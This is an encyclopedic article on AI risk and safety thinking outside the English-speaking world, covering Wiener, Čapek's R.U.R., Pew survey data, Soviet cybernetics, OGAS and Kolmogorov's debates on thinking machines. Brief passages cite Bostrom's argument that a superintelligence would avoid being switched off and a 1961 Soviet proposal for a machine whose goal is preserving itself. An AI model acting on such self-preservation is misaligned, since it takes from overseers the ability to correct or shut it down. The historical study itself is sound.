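# AI risk thought and safety communities outside the English-speaking world

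## Background: the English-language debate and how to tell independent ideas from borrowed ones

People have argued about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in many languages, and in some of them for about as long as in English. At various times since the 1950s, authors writing in Russian, Polish, German, French, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and several African languages have asked whether machines can think, who is responsible for what machines do, and whether machines could escape human control. English-language authors produced the best-known version of the argument and most of its vocabulary, and some authors in other languages took the argument from them. Others wrote too early to have done so, and in many cases the record is too thin to be sure.

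### The main terms

AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm, from accidents and misuse up to the loss of human control. AI safety is the research and policy meant to prevent such harm. AI ethics is the study of what is right in building and using AI, including questions of fairness, dignity, responsibility and the moral status of the systems themselves. The two fields overlap a good deal. For example, a hiring program that marks down applications from women is both unfair and harmful, and whether people call this an ethics problem or a safety problem depends mostly on who is talking.

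Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. It is narrower than safety, since a system that helps a fraudster empty bank accounts is aligned with its user but unsafe for other people. People disagree about whose intentions should count. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment in its glossary to allow for the intentions and values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice among these matters a great deal for a country whose people mostly use systems built elsewhere. The glossary also distinguishes a system's safety (it is unlikely to cause harm) from its security (it resists interference such as cyberattacks), while many languages have a single word for both.

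Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive form, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions, without any machine seizing it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Loss of control could lead to such a catastrophe, but a rogue program that nobody can delete may also be only an expensive nuisance. An existential catastrophe could also happen without loss of control, if people used an obedient system to build a weapon.

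### The English-language line

The usual starting point is Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication by feedback in machines, living things and societies. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. He cited checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. Such machines also act faster than people can follow, so their owners may not know until too late that they should switch them off. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. Wiener wrote that with such machines we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", which is very nearly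 how people now state the alignment problem.

Before Wiener, the British mathematician Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us and at some stage take control, according to Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The British statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen in a 1965 article. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its fullest form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, a machine intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, could have almost any final goal, and that under most goals it would have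 reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

These ideas made front-page news on 30 May 2023, when a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia among the notable signatories, so by then the English-language debate included people from outside the English-speaking world.

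### Independent, parallel or borrowed

An idea has an independent origin when somebody reaches it without contact with an earlier statement of it in another language. Diffusion is the spread of an idea through translation, travel, funding or institutions. A parallel reaction is an intermediate case in which two authors read the same source, very often Wiener, and draw the same conclusion without knowing of each other. It is easy to mistake for independent origin because the texts look alike and neither cites the other. Only the parts of each text that don't derive from the shared source can count as original.

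Dates are the best evidence because only they can rule out borrowing, but it matters which date is used. Muehlhauser traces Good's idea of an intelligence explosion back from his 1965 article to a 1959 text. Someone who wrote about self-improving machines in 1961 would therefore predate the article but not the 1959 text. Neither date shows whether a reader in Kyiv or Warsaw could have obtained a copy. The date of a translation helps with that, but it mainly shows when an idea became available to general readers, and specialists often read the original years earlier.

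A citation comes close to proving that an author knew a source, but a missing one proves very little, because popular writers seldom cite anyone and Soviet authors of the early 1950s had political reasons not to admit borrowing from an American.

Personal contact can be overrated as evidence that an idea was borrowed. Wiener spent 1935–36 at National Tsing Hua University in Peking, according to the biographical note in his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He cannot have brought the finished theory of cybernetics with him, because he formulated it after the Second World War, in the period when he worked with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Rosenblueth's role also means that cybernetics, the supposed English-language source, came partly from work across a border.

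Funding is easier to trace. If a Californian foundation pays for a study group abroad and the group reads Bostrom, the obvious explanation for its members' vocabulary is that they borrowed it. But the grant does not show that nobody there worried about AI risk before, since people who already did are the most likely to apply.

The more unusual a shared phrase is, the more strongly it suggests borrowing. Wiener explained the idea of a literal-minded machine using the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie and the fisherman from the *Arabian Nights*, and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which the talisman comes from India. An Egyptian author who compares AI to a genie may have read Wiener, but is more likely to have heard the tale as a child. A word-for-word Arabic version of Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine would be strong evidence of borrowing.

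### A worked example: *R.U.R.*

The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*) came out in November 1920, according to History-Computer, and opened in Prague in 1921. In it, a factory sells artificial workers all over the world, and the workers rebel and exterminate the human race. The factory makes their livers and brains in vats, spins their nerves on bobbins and assembles their bodies like cars, so calling them machines is a little loose. The word "robot" comes from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their masters. Karel's brother Josef thought of the name, according to the 1933 newspaper account behind *Inventing Roboti* (2022), by Čapek and Čapek.

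Čapek could not have borrowed from the debate about computers, because he published 28 years before Wiener's book *Cybernetics* and 45 years before Good's article. He may, however, have borrowed from older fiction. In the nineteenth century, the English novelist Samuel Butler imagined machines taking control of mankind (Wiener credits him with the prediction). Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* is older still, and popular versions of the golem legend, about a clay servant that runs amok, are set in Prague itself. Čapek's letters, or a list of what he had read, could help settle whether he drew on these stories.

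There is good evidence that *R.U.R.* had a more immediate cause, the First World War. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* connects the play with Čapek's horror at the war's mechanical and chemical weapons, and quotes him telling the London *Saturday Review* that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". An author's account of his motives is not conclusive, since people forget what they have read. Still, it is fair to conclude that *R.U.R.* arose independently of the English-language AI debate, though its independence from earlier stories of rebellious creations remains unproved.

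The word "robot" is a much easier case because it clearly spread from Czech into English. It arrived with Paul Selver's translation of Čapek's play, which the Theatre Guild published in the United States, and it replaced "automaton" and "android" in many languages. Blackbird (2022), an online literary journal that republished an early English edition, found that American newspapers gave Čapek's country as Hungary or Russia. If even reviewers of the play could lose track of its source that quickly, later authors' silence about where they got an idea is weak evidence that they thought of it themselves.

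It is harder to say whether Čapek's warning spread along with the word "robot". An essay on the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs website interprets the play as a criticism of the commercial exploitation of technology, with overproduction bringing on the crisis. Wiener's bottle factory also overproduces. Wiener compared intelligent machines with slaves too, and wrote that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, which could serve as a summary of Čapek's plot. He may well have known the play, but his 1960 article names Butler, the *Arabian Nights* and Jacobs, and never Čapek. He could also have got these ideas elsewhere, since any educated person of his generation knew about slave revolts and gluts of unsold goods. The main danger is also different, because Čapek's robots stop obeying, while the machine in Wiener's bottle factory does exactly what its owner told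 it to do. It is therefore possible that Wiener borrowed from Čapek, but this evidence does not show that he did.

### Worry about AI in different countries

Polls measure how much whole populations worry about AI, which is a separate question from where the arguments came from. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey in 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 and put the same question to 5,023 Americans in June. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the results for twelve of the countries, in per cent. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the three answers.

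| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 0 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 1 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 4 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
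| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

The median share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI is 47% across the four mainly English-speaking countries and 32% across the other 21. In the United States, the share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). But language looks like a poor explanation for the gap between the two groups of countries, because Italians, Brazilians and Greeks worry about as much as Americans and Australians, and more than the British. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over are more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35, a wider gap than the one between the United States and South Korea.

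The low figures also need careful interpretation. About a quarter of Indians gave none of the three answers, and excluding them would raise India's figure from 19% to about 26%. Only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI. South Koreans did answer, and most chose "equally concerned and excited", which does not suggest indifference. Trust in government may also affect the answers, since 89% of Indians trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. People who expect the government to deal with a danger may report less concern while thinking the danger just as large.

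Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons in the polling company's 2026 survey agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous. Pew's British figure a year earlier was 39%, but Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while Ipsos let them report both, and many did. The two pollsters' results for Latin America are also hard to reconcile. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) places the region with Asia among the more positive parts of the world, while Brazil is near the top of Pew's list for concern.

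Above all, Pew asked about AI in daily life, so someone who answered "more concerned" may have had in mind a job, a child's homework, faked videos or human extinction. The figures do not separate these worries or show whether they came from a local philosopher, a Hollywood film or a translated bestseller. The 25 countries Pew surveyed do not include China, Russia or any Arab state.

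## Soviet cybernetics from condemnation to economic planning, 1950 to the 1980s

Soviet journalists began writing about thinking machines in 1950, two years after Wiener published *Cybernetics*, and at first they attacked him. In 1961 the Communist Party included cybernetics in its official programme, and by the 1970s the main Soviet school of AI treated its subject as a branch of management.

### The campaign against Wiener

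In January 1950 the American magazine *Time* put a computer in military uniform on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. Boris Agapov, science editor of the newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*, replied in May with a mocking article. He wrote that capitalists had a "sweet dream" of obedient robots replacing class-conscious workers and soldiers who might refuse to fight. The historian Slava Gerovitch writes in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) that Agapov had not read Wiener and took what he knew of cybernetics from *Time*. Other writers assumed that the article was a signal from the authorities and joined in the criticism. Libraries withdrew Wiener's book from general circulation, so later critics mostly copied earlier ones.

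Wiener had written that computers were "bound to devalue the human brain", as the industrial revolution had devalued the human arm. He expected most people would soon have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for, and he meant this as a criticism of societies that run on buying and selling. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii mistook the prediction for a wish, and in 1951 he accused "semanticists-cannibals" of concluding from it that a large part of humanity must be exterminated. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) quotes a calmer attack from a 1954 philosophical dictionary, whose editors called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". They said it served to turn workers into extensions of the machine and to replace people who fight for their interests with machines that do not.

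Apart from the insults, the critics had much the same worry as Wiener, that automation takes away ordinary people's bargaining power. The critics added a motive for automating, which was that robots never strike. In *Capital*, Marx had already described machinery as a weapon against strikes, so this argument did not come from Wiener, although the news about computers plainly came from America. Agapov's robots are nearly the opposite of Čapek's, because the danger is that they would never rebel.

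The campaign did little to slow the building of computers. In the same month as the *Time* cover, the Soviet government issued a secret decree that launched two rival projects for large machines, the BESM and the Strela (Gerovitch, 2001, *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*). In Kiev, 12 designers and 15 technicians under Sergei Lebedev finished a smaller computer, the MESM, in December 1951. It was the first stored-program computer to run in continental Europe, and mathematicians soon came from Moscow to use it for weapons calculations. Lebedev was telling the Soviet government that computers could correct a missile's course in flight while the Soviet press condemned American plans for automatic weapons.

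Engineers protected themselves by saying "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information", because the usual words suggested that machines think. This was easier because the critics attacked comparisons between brains and computers but praised computers themselves as a real achievement. Gerovitch argues that separating computers from these comparisons confined Soviet computing largely to mathematical physics and ruled out models of living things and societies.

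### The return of cybernetics

Cybernetics regained acceptance through the weapons programme. In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a young military engineer, found Wiener's book in the secret library of the design bureau responsible for the Strela computer and decided it was serious science. He drafted an article with his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov. They recruited Sergei Sobolev, who directed the mathematical work on nuclear weapons and whose reputation gave them political protection. The editors of *Voprosy filosofii* (Problems of Philosophy), which was still printing attacks on cybernetics, agreed to publish the article if the Party allowed it. Party officials asked for public lectures first, and the article appeared in 1955 as "The Main Features of Cybernetics".

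The three authors restated Wiener's ideas in safer language. They changed his "feedback mechanism" to "the theory of feedback" and used the word "theory" six times in their definition of the field. They quoted only one passage from him, where he says that information is neither matter nor energy and that materialism has to allow for this. Earlier critics had cited the first half as proof that cybernetics led to religion.

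They also presented Wiener as an enemy of capitalism who feared that robots would replace workers, but said that automation in a socialist society would make labour easier and more productive. This kept the critics' account of the danger but exempted the Soviet Union, since a socialist state has nothing to fear from automation if it hurts workers only because capitalists own the machines. In another essay, *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), Gerovitch recalls that Wiener himself attacked official control of communication in both countries, under McCarthy and under Stalin.

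Ernest Kolman, a philosopher with a long record of denouncing mathematicians, defended cybernetics in the same issue. In a lecture the year before, he had argued that the West was unlikely to pay for institutes and congresses just to spread bad philosophy, since cheaper propaganda was available. The point is sensible, but an opponent's spending on a field is not enough to show that the field is worth copying.

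Kolman's article also gave cybernetics a long history full of Russians. Peters finds this history close to outlandish, but names a real predecessor whom Kolman left out, the early Bolshevik Aleksandr Bogdanov, who published a general science of organisation called *Tectology* in 1913. Peters raises the possibility that Wiener saw it in translation in the 1920s or 1930s, which would make cybernetics partly a Russian idea.

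The Soviet Academy of Sciences created a Council for Cybernetics in 1959 under Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral. In October 1961 the council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, a volume on computer uses from medicine to transport, in time for the Party's Twenty-Second Congress. In its new Programme, the Party promised wide use of cybernetics and computers in industry, planning, accounting and management. Berg declared in 1962 that computers would solve "the problem of continuous optimal planning and control".

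### An optimal plan in miniature

The mathematics for such planning already existed. Leonid Kantorovich, who later won a Nobel Prize, had developed a method under Stalin for finding the best plan when inputs are scarce, now called linear programming.

A factory makes stoves and beds out of steel and has 10,000 kg of steel for the quarter. A stove takes 40 kg, and the planners value it at 120 roubles. A bed takes 20 kg, and they value it at 40 roubles. The region needs no more than 150 stoves. With *s* for the number of stoves and *b* for the number of beds, the problem is:

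- maximise 120*s* + 40*b*
- while 40*s* + 20*b* ≤ 10,000 and *s* ≤ 150, with neither number below zero.

A kilogram of steel is worth 3 roubles in a stove and 2 roubles in a bed, so the factory should make stoves up to the limit of 150. These use 6,000 kg of steel, and the remaining 4,000 kg is enough for 200 beds. This plan is worth 18,000 + 8,000 = 26,000 roubles.

The shadow price of steel is how much the best possible total would rise if the factory had one more kilogram. That kilogram would go into beds, because the region needs no more stoves. It would make a twentieth of a bed, so the shadow price is 2 roubles. The shadow price of the limit on stoves is 40 roubles, because raising the limit by one would add a stove worth 120 roubles but take 80 roubles' worth of steel away from beds.

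The two prices prove that no better plan exists. The value of any plan, 120*s* + 40*b*, equals 2 × (40*s* + 20*b*) + 40*s*. Since 40*s* + 20*b* cannot exceed 10,000 and *s* cannot exceed 150, the total cannot exceed 20,000 + 6,000 = 26,000 roubles, which the plan above reaches.

Shadow prices also let people make decisions without recalculating the whole plan. If a workshop wants to make a cupboard worth 50 roubles from 30 kg of steel, the manager can see that the steel is worth 60 roubles elsewhere and refuse. But the price holds only while conditions stay roughly the same. If the steel supply fell below 6,000 kg, every kilogram would go into stoves and the price would jump to 3 roubles per kilogram. A planner therefore needs fresh figures from every factory, which for a whole economy is an enormous amount of data.

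Even with perfect figures, the method has two difficulties. The shadow price comes from scarcity, which was awkward for Marxists who derived value from labour. The method also takes the planners' valuations of 120 and 40 roubles as given. If the ministry instead asked for the largest number of items, the computer would correctly return a plan for 500 beds and no stoves, worth only 20,000 roubles, which is the same kind of failure as in Wiener's bottle factory.

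### Kitov's and Glushkov's networks

In 1959, Kitov proposed collecting the figures through a "unified automated management system". It would have linked computers at large factories and government agencies, but Khrushchev never supported it, according to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020). Peters notes that recent scholarship credits Kitov as the first person to propose a nationwide computer network for civilian use.

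Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, then developed a larger plan called OGAS, the all-state automated system for managing the economy. An essay in the New East Digital Archive describes three tiers, with some 20,000 production sites at the bottom, hundreds of regional centres above them and one central point at the top. The network would have been very expensive, but Glushkov expected it to save five times the investment over the first fifteen years, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. On 1 October 1970 the Soviet leadership refused to fund it. The Party congress of 1971 approved only an expansion of local information systems.

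Accounts differ even on who opposed him. P2P Foundation places OGAS under the Central Statistical Administration and blames Vasily Garbuzov, who saw it as a threat to his Ministry of Finance. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* lists the statistical office, the ministries and the State Planning Committee among the main opponents. The office could have changed sides, depending on whether it expected to run the network or lose work to it.

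Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, compares OGAS with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which went online in 1969. The American state subsidised researchers who cooperated, while Soviet ministries competed with one another unchecked. He added in an interview with CaMP Anthropology that these bureaucracies were free to defend a status quo that suited them.

Gerovitch puts more emphasis on what the network was for. He writes in his Baltic Worlds essay that officials saw computerised decisions as a threat to their power, so they stalled the economic reform with reviews and reorganisations. By his account, once the reform had failed, nobody had a clear use for a national network.

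Peters and Gerovitch agree about what obstructed the network but imply different remedies. Peters's account implies that an arbiter with enough authority could have forced the ministries to connect their computers. Gerovitch's account suggests that a finished network might have changed very little, because the government that needed reforming also decided what the computers were for. Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, blames excessive centralisation as well as the ministries, which fits Peters's picture of unregulated competition only if the state was formally centralised but weak in practice.

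Later events favour Gerovitch's view. In the 1970s the government spent heavily on computers but left the management structure unchanged and let each ministry build a system incompatible with the others. Nautilus reports that the number of documents in circulation rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron. Some of this growth would probably have happened without computers, but they clearly did not stop it.

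The comparison with ARPANET is the weakest part of Peters's case. A reviewer for Furtherfield called his thesis specious and complained that the book has too little on how the Soviet projects ran. ARPANET was also a much easier project, since it involved connecting research computers, not running an economy or taking decisions away from ministers.

Even with the ministries' full cooperation, OGAS could not have worked on the equipment available in the late 1960s. Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. The Moscow institute that was supposed to develop the nationwide system received its first computer in 1967, a slow and unreliable machine that had to be installed in a local high school. The institute's first network consisted of only two computers.

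### Pospelov's situational management

Linear programming requires a list of products, a limit on every input and one quantity to maximise. Dmitry Pospelov, a mathematician and computer scientist at the Academy of Sciences, thought that many of the things people have to manage lack all three. From the mid-1960s he developed situational management, which became the core of the Academy's AI programme (Kirtchik 2023, *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*). He intended it for seaports, cities, large companies and ecosystems, each of which is unique and includes people with wills of their own. Nobody can write the purpose of such a system as a formula for a computer to maximise.

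Pospelov wanted to describe the situation to the machine in something closer to ordinary language. He relied on the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin, who had studied how railway dispatchers think. The machine would store facts in terms such as "very far", "quite far" and "neither far nor close", along with rules for reasoning with them and typical roles and scenarios. A port's system, for example, might record that a ship carrying fruit is close, that the nearest berth is almost free and that the other berths are far away. It could then advise the ship to wait without anyone having to put a price on the fruit or solve an equation.

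In a 1972 book, Pushkin and Pospelov contrasted this with the General Problem Solver, a program by the Americans Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. They objected that it treated thinking as a walk through a maze, with the options given at each turn, whereas in real life people first have to work out the options. Their own design, the giromat, named after a device in a novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, would model its surroundings and construct the maze itself. The research programme was therefore partly a reply to American work, but its account of how people think came largely from Soviet psychology.

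Pospelov also drew on the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin, who studied simple automata that learn by playing games. Tsetlin and his colleagues believed that agents often reach a common goal better through local coordination than under central command. Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky explained the idea to general readers in *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor* (1984). The idea contradicted official doctrine when applied to the economy, and it would also have been an argument against OGAS.

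The practical results were modest. Kirtchik mentions some applications and trials in management, industry and medical diagnosis. Germogen Pospelov, a namesake of Dmitry's who led the campaign for official recognition of AI, counted about 250 specialists in the country in 1986. The Academy gave AI its own council in 1987, just as economists were turning to the market to coordinate the economy.

### What Soviet authors feared

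Most of these people feared what others would do with computers, or would fail to do without them. Agapov cast factory owners and generals as villains. Glushkov expected planning on paper to swell the bureaucracy, while some Soviet liberals disliked OGAS because it would centralize too much control. American officials feared that the Soviet state would get better computers than theirs. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that if the United States kept neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". Kennedy's science adviser thought the idea of a cybernetics gap was ridiculous, and he was right, given the state of Soviet equipment.

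Soviet researchers seldom discussed machines with aims of their own. Germogen Pospelov told the Academy in 1986 that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist", and most of his colleagues also regarded computers as tools for human thought. Exceptions included the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who thought artificial minds were possible in principle, and the philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, who imagined a supreme machine called Control System in a 1964 story.

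A machine can do harm without thinking or wanting anything, though, as Wiener's bottle factory does. Wiener published that warning in 1960 and visited the Soviet Union that June, to great enthusiasm. But Kitov and his co-authors had introduced him to Soviet readers as a critic of capitalism, although his warning applies equally to a socialist bottle factory.

Dmitry Pospelov came closest to Wiener's concern about purpose when he argued that nobody can formalise the purpose of a city. Wiener had advised making sure of the purpose before starting the machine, which in Pospelov's view nobody could do for a city. Pospelov proposed making the machine reason about situations more as people do. Kirtchik describes this as a way to help managers with systems too complex for them, and does not mention the possibility that such a machine might escape their control.

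## Can machines think and surpass us? Soviet-bloc debates and Russian cosmism, 1961 to today

Andrey Kolmogorov, the mathematician who gave probability theory its modern foundations, was one of the few Soviet scientists who took artificial minds seriously. In a lecture called "Automata and Life" at Moscow State University on 6 April 1961, he argued that people could in principle build beings that live and think.

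The lecture made the authorities uneasy. Aksel Berg, head of the Academy's Council for Cybernetics, sent Kolmogorov an inquiry while the magazine *Tekhnika–molodezhi* was preparing a popular account of the lecture. In his reply, *Письмо А. И. Бергу* (Letter to A. I. Berg, 1961), Kolmogorov defended his theses and said that many people in the country shared them. He promised that the editors would listen if the president of the Academy found the article wholly inadmissible. The magazine printed the article that October and November. Berg wrote in 1962 that machines do not think and never will, because only the living nerve cells of a human brain can think.

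### Kolmogorov's test

Kolmogorov held that a system thinks, whatever it is made of, if one can sensibly discuss problems of modern science or literature with it. He reached this view by considering space travel. Friedrich Engels had defined life as the form in which protein bodies exist, which was reasonable while all known life was on Earth. But a cosmonaut might meet a thinking being in the form of a mould spread over rocks, and a definition of thinking that includes the mould cannot exclude a machine merely because of its material.

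*Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol’man and Pekelis, 1968) reprinted the lecture, in which Kolmogorov credits Turing with a simpler and shorter version of the question. He thought Turing's version missed the point because it asked whether a machine could pass for a human. A machine that calculated too well would be recognized as a machine in Turing's game but could still pass Kolmogorov's test. Kolmogorov therefore adapted the idea of a test to minds unlike ours, including better ones.

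In *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* (On the Discussion about the Prospects of Cybernetics), the Czech philosopher Ladislav Tondl (1963) pointed out that a machine that does not think may still convince somebody that it does. This is a gap in both Turing's test and Kolmogorov's. Kolmogorov's partial answer was that people also judge one another's minds by behaviour, and anyone who rejects such evidence has no reply to a solipsist, who doubts that other people have minds at all.

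### Undecidable questions and very large numbers

Some opponents relied on mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. These opponents argued that a computer with a fixed program has limits of this kind, while a human can step outside the system and see the right answer, so no machine can equal human thought.

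Kolmogorov replied that this assumes people can answer every question correctly and calculate without limit. To gain such powers, he joked, humanity would have to settle the stars and pass its calculations down through the generations. Tondl likewise argued that neither machines nor people can solve algorithmically unsolvable problems, and that both can fall back on trial and error.

The reply is sound. To see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true, a person must know that the system is consistent, and there is no hope of knowing that about anything as complicated as a brain. But Turing gave much the same reply in 1950, in the article Kolmogorov cited, so it is probably not an independent discovery.

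Kolmogorov's own account of what limits machines is more original. Three switches that each point left or right have 2³ = 8 combined positions. A lamp can be on or off in each position, so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules connect the lamp to the switches, and a patient person could write them all down. Five switches have 32 positions and 2³² = 4,294,967,296 rules, too many for anyone to write down.

He called a number small if one can go through every scheme connecting that many elements. A number is medium if one can go through the elements but not the schemes, and large if one cannot even go through the elements but can still devise a notation for them. His rough limits were:

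| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 10 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| Large | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10 to the power 10¹⁰ |

A problem that can only be solved by searching through a large number of cases will stay out of reach however good computers become. The argument for this limit does not rely on infinity or the human spirit. The limit also gives people no advantage over machines, since the machine's figure is higher in every row of the table.

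Kolmogorov was much less impressed by the machines of his day. Enthusiasts boasted of programs that composed music, and he explained how one worked. The programmers store about 70 cowboy songs or hymns. The machine takes four notes, looks for the same four in the songs, and copies the note that follows. It then repeats this with the latest four notes. If it matched seven notes at a time, it would almost never find them in two different songs, so it would copy one song to the end. If it matched only two, it would produce a cacophony. He thought this had very little to do with composing, and that nobody could model a composer without first understanding how beings that want music differ from beings that don't.

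### Machines with aims of their own

People often asked Kolmogorov whether machines could reproduce and improve in the process, feel joy, want something, or set themselves problems their designers had not given them. He refused to rule any of this out by definition.

The question about reproduction differs in mechanism from Good's intelligence explosion, though the two sound alike. Kolmogorov was thinking of evolution, in which copies vary and the better ones survive, whereas Good's machines deliberately design their successors, so their progress accelerates. The more likely common source is the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, who had lectured on self-reproducing automata in the late 1940s.

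Kolmogorov also said that the aims of evolving systems change as they evolve. This implies that machines that reproduce and evolve may not keep the aims their makers gave them, which is a serious reason for worry, but he did not draw that conclusion. He mentioned a story by Stanisław Lem about a machine that wants to control humanity, called the story witty, and then asked whether intelligent aliens must look like humans.

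Soviet readers could already find the danger in fiction. In "Crabs on the Island" (1958), Anatoly Dneprov described an inventor who wants to breed a weapon by natural selection. His metal crabs build copies of themselves and fight over scrap, and one of them kills him for the metal in his teeth.

Philosophers came close to the same subject without noticing the danger. Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1961), in *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, a translation of an exchange published in Moscow the year before, imagined a machine with artificial sense organs and a store of human knowledge. People would write its general algorithm. The algorithm would generate many possible programs of action and choose the best by a built-in criterion, and in that sense the machine would set its own goals. Their example of a criterion was the preservation of the machine's own structure. (The American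 translators wrote "storage", but the Russian word was probably *sokhranenie*, which can mean either.)

Borshchev and colleagues included self-preservation to show that a machine could have a goal, but they did not discuss what the machine would do if somebody tried to switch it off. Bostrom, by contrast, expected self-preservation to follow from almost any goal.

Their opponent, M. N. Andryushchenko, answered that only living things have needs. An animal cut off from its surroundings dies, while a computer stays in the best condition when isolated. A toy that steers around obstacles would just as readily run into them if its maker had wired it that way. Needs are a good explanation of why animals want things, but this doesn't show that only things with needs can pursue goals, since a chess program tries to win even though losing does it no harm.

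Ernest Kolman, who had defended cybernetics in 1955, now opposed Kolmogorov. He conceded that machines might one day reproduce and improve themselves, but said they would owe these abilities entirely to their designers. He also complained that Kolmogorov's side stretched the word "machine" to cover people, which he compared to calling a dog a chair because both have four legs. This complaint is fair against anyone who settles the matter by definition. His point about designers is weaker, because designers can build a machine that learns things they did not foresee, as Wiener's checkers programs already illustrated.

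Tondl reported a better objection from the engineers Ivan Artobolevsky and Aron Kobrinsky. They expected automata to solve more and more intellectual problems, but in ways less and less like human thought. Tondl compared this with the history of tools, where the stone hammer resembles a fist but the rolling mill, which does the work far better, looks nothing like one.

The history of Soviet computer chess supports them. Kirtchik recounts that Mikhail Donskoy's group built Kaissa, which became the world computer chess champion by searching through combinations of moves. The grandmaster Mikhail Botvinnik spent decades on a rival program modelled on how a master thinks, but never got it to play competitively. Soviet AI researchers nevertheless classed Kaissa as operations research because it did not imitate human thought, so by their definition a machine could surpass people at every intellectual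 task without counting as AI.

### Ilyenkov: thought as a social activity

The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, a Marxist often in trouble with official Marxists, thought both sides were looking for the source of the mind in the wrong place. According to Jacobs (2025), in *On the Soul*, his whole philosophy comes down to the question of where the mind comes from. Ilyenkov thought it comes from outside the individual, because children become able to think by using things that other people have made, sharing tasks with them and learning their language. In his view, a brain is necessary for this but can't produce thought by itself.

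His favourite evidence came from a school in Zagorsk, near Moscow, where the psychologist Aleksandr Meshcheryakov taught fifty deaf-blind children, as *Ascent toward the ideal* describes. One of the pupils, Aleksandr Suvorov, later earned a doctorate in psychology. In *The philosophical disability of reason*, Chukhrov (2020) recounts that a student asked Suvorov how his mind could have developed without sight or hearing. Suvorov answered that he and his fellow pupils saw and heard with the eyes of their friends and of all humankind.

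Ilyenkov concluded that copying a brain would not produce a thinking machine, and that one would have to create a whole civilisation of machines, independent of the human one. He also argued that real thinking can hold a contradiction and work through it, whereas a computer has to remove it. Yury Lotman, the leading figure of the Tartu–Moscow school of semiotics, was friendlier to cybernetics but reached a related view. In 1977 he proposed that a theory of AI should start from culture, as a collective mind, rather than from individual consciousness.

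Suvorov's case is strong evidence that a human mind needs other people, but it does not show that other kinds of mind are impossible. It may even count against Ilyenkov. If a child can do without sight and hearing because what matters is taking part in a shared life, it is less clear why the participant must have a human body. Current language models are a difficult case for him because they learn from a vast amount of writing produced by human social life but did not grow up in that life. He could answer that reading about a life is different from living it, but he would then have to say what the difference prevents a machine from doing.

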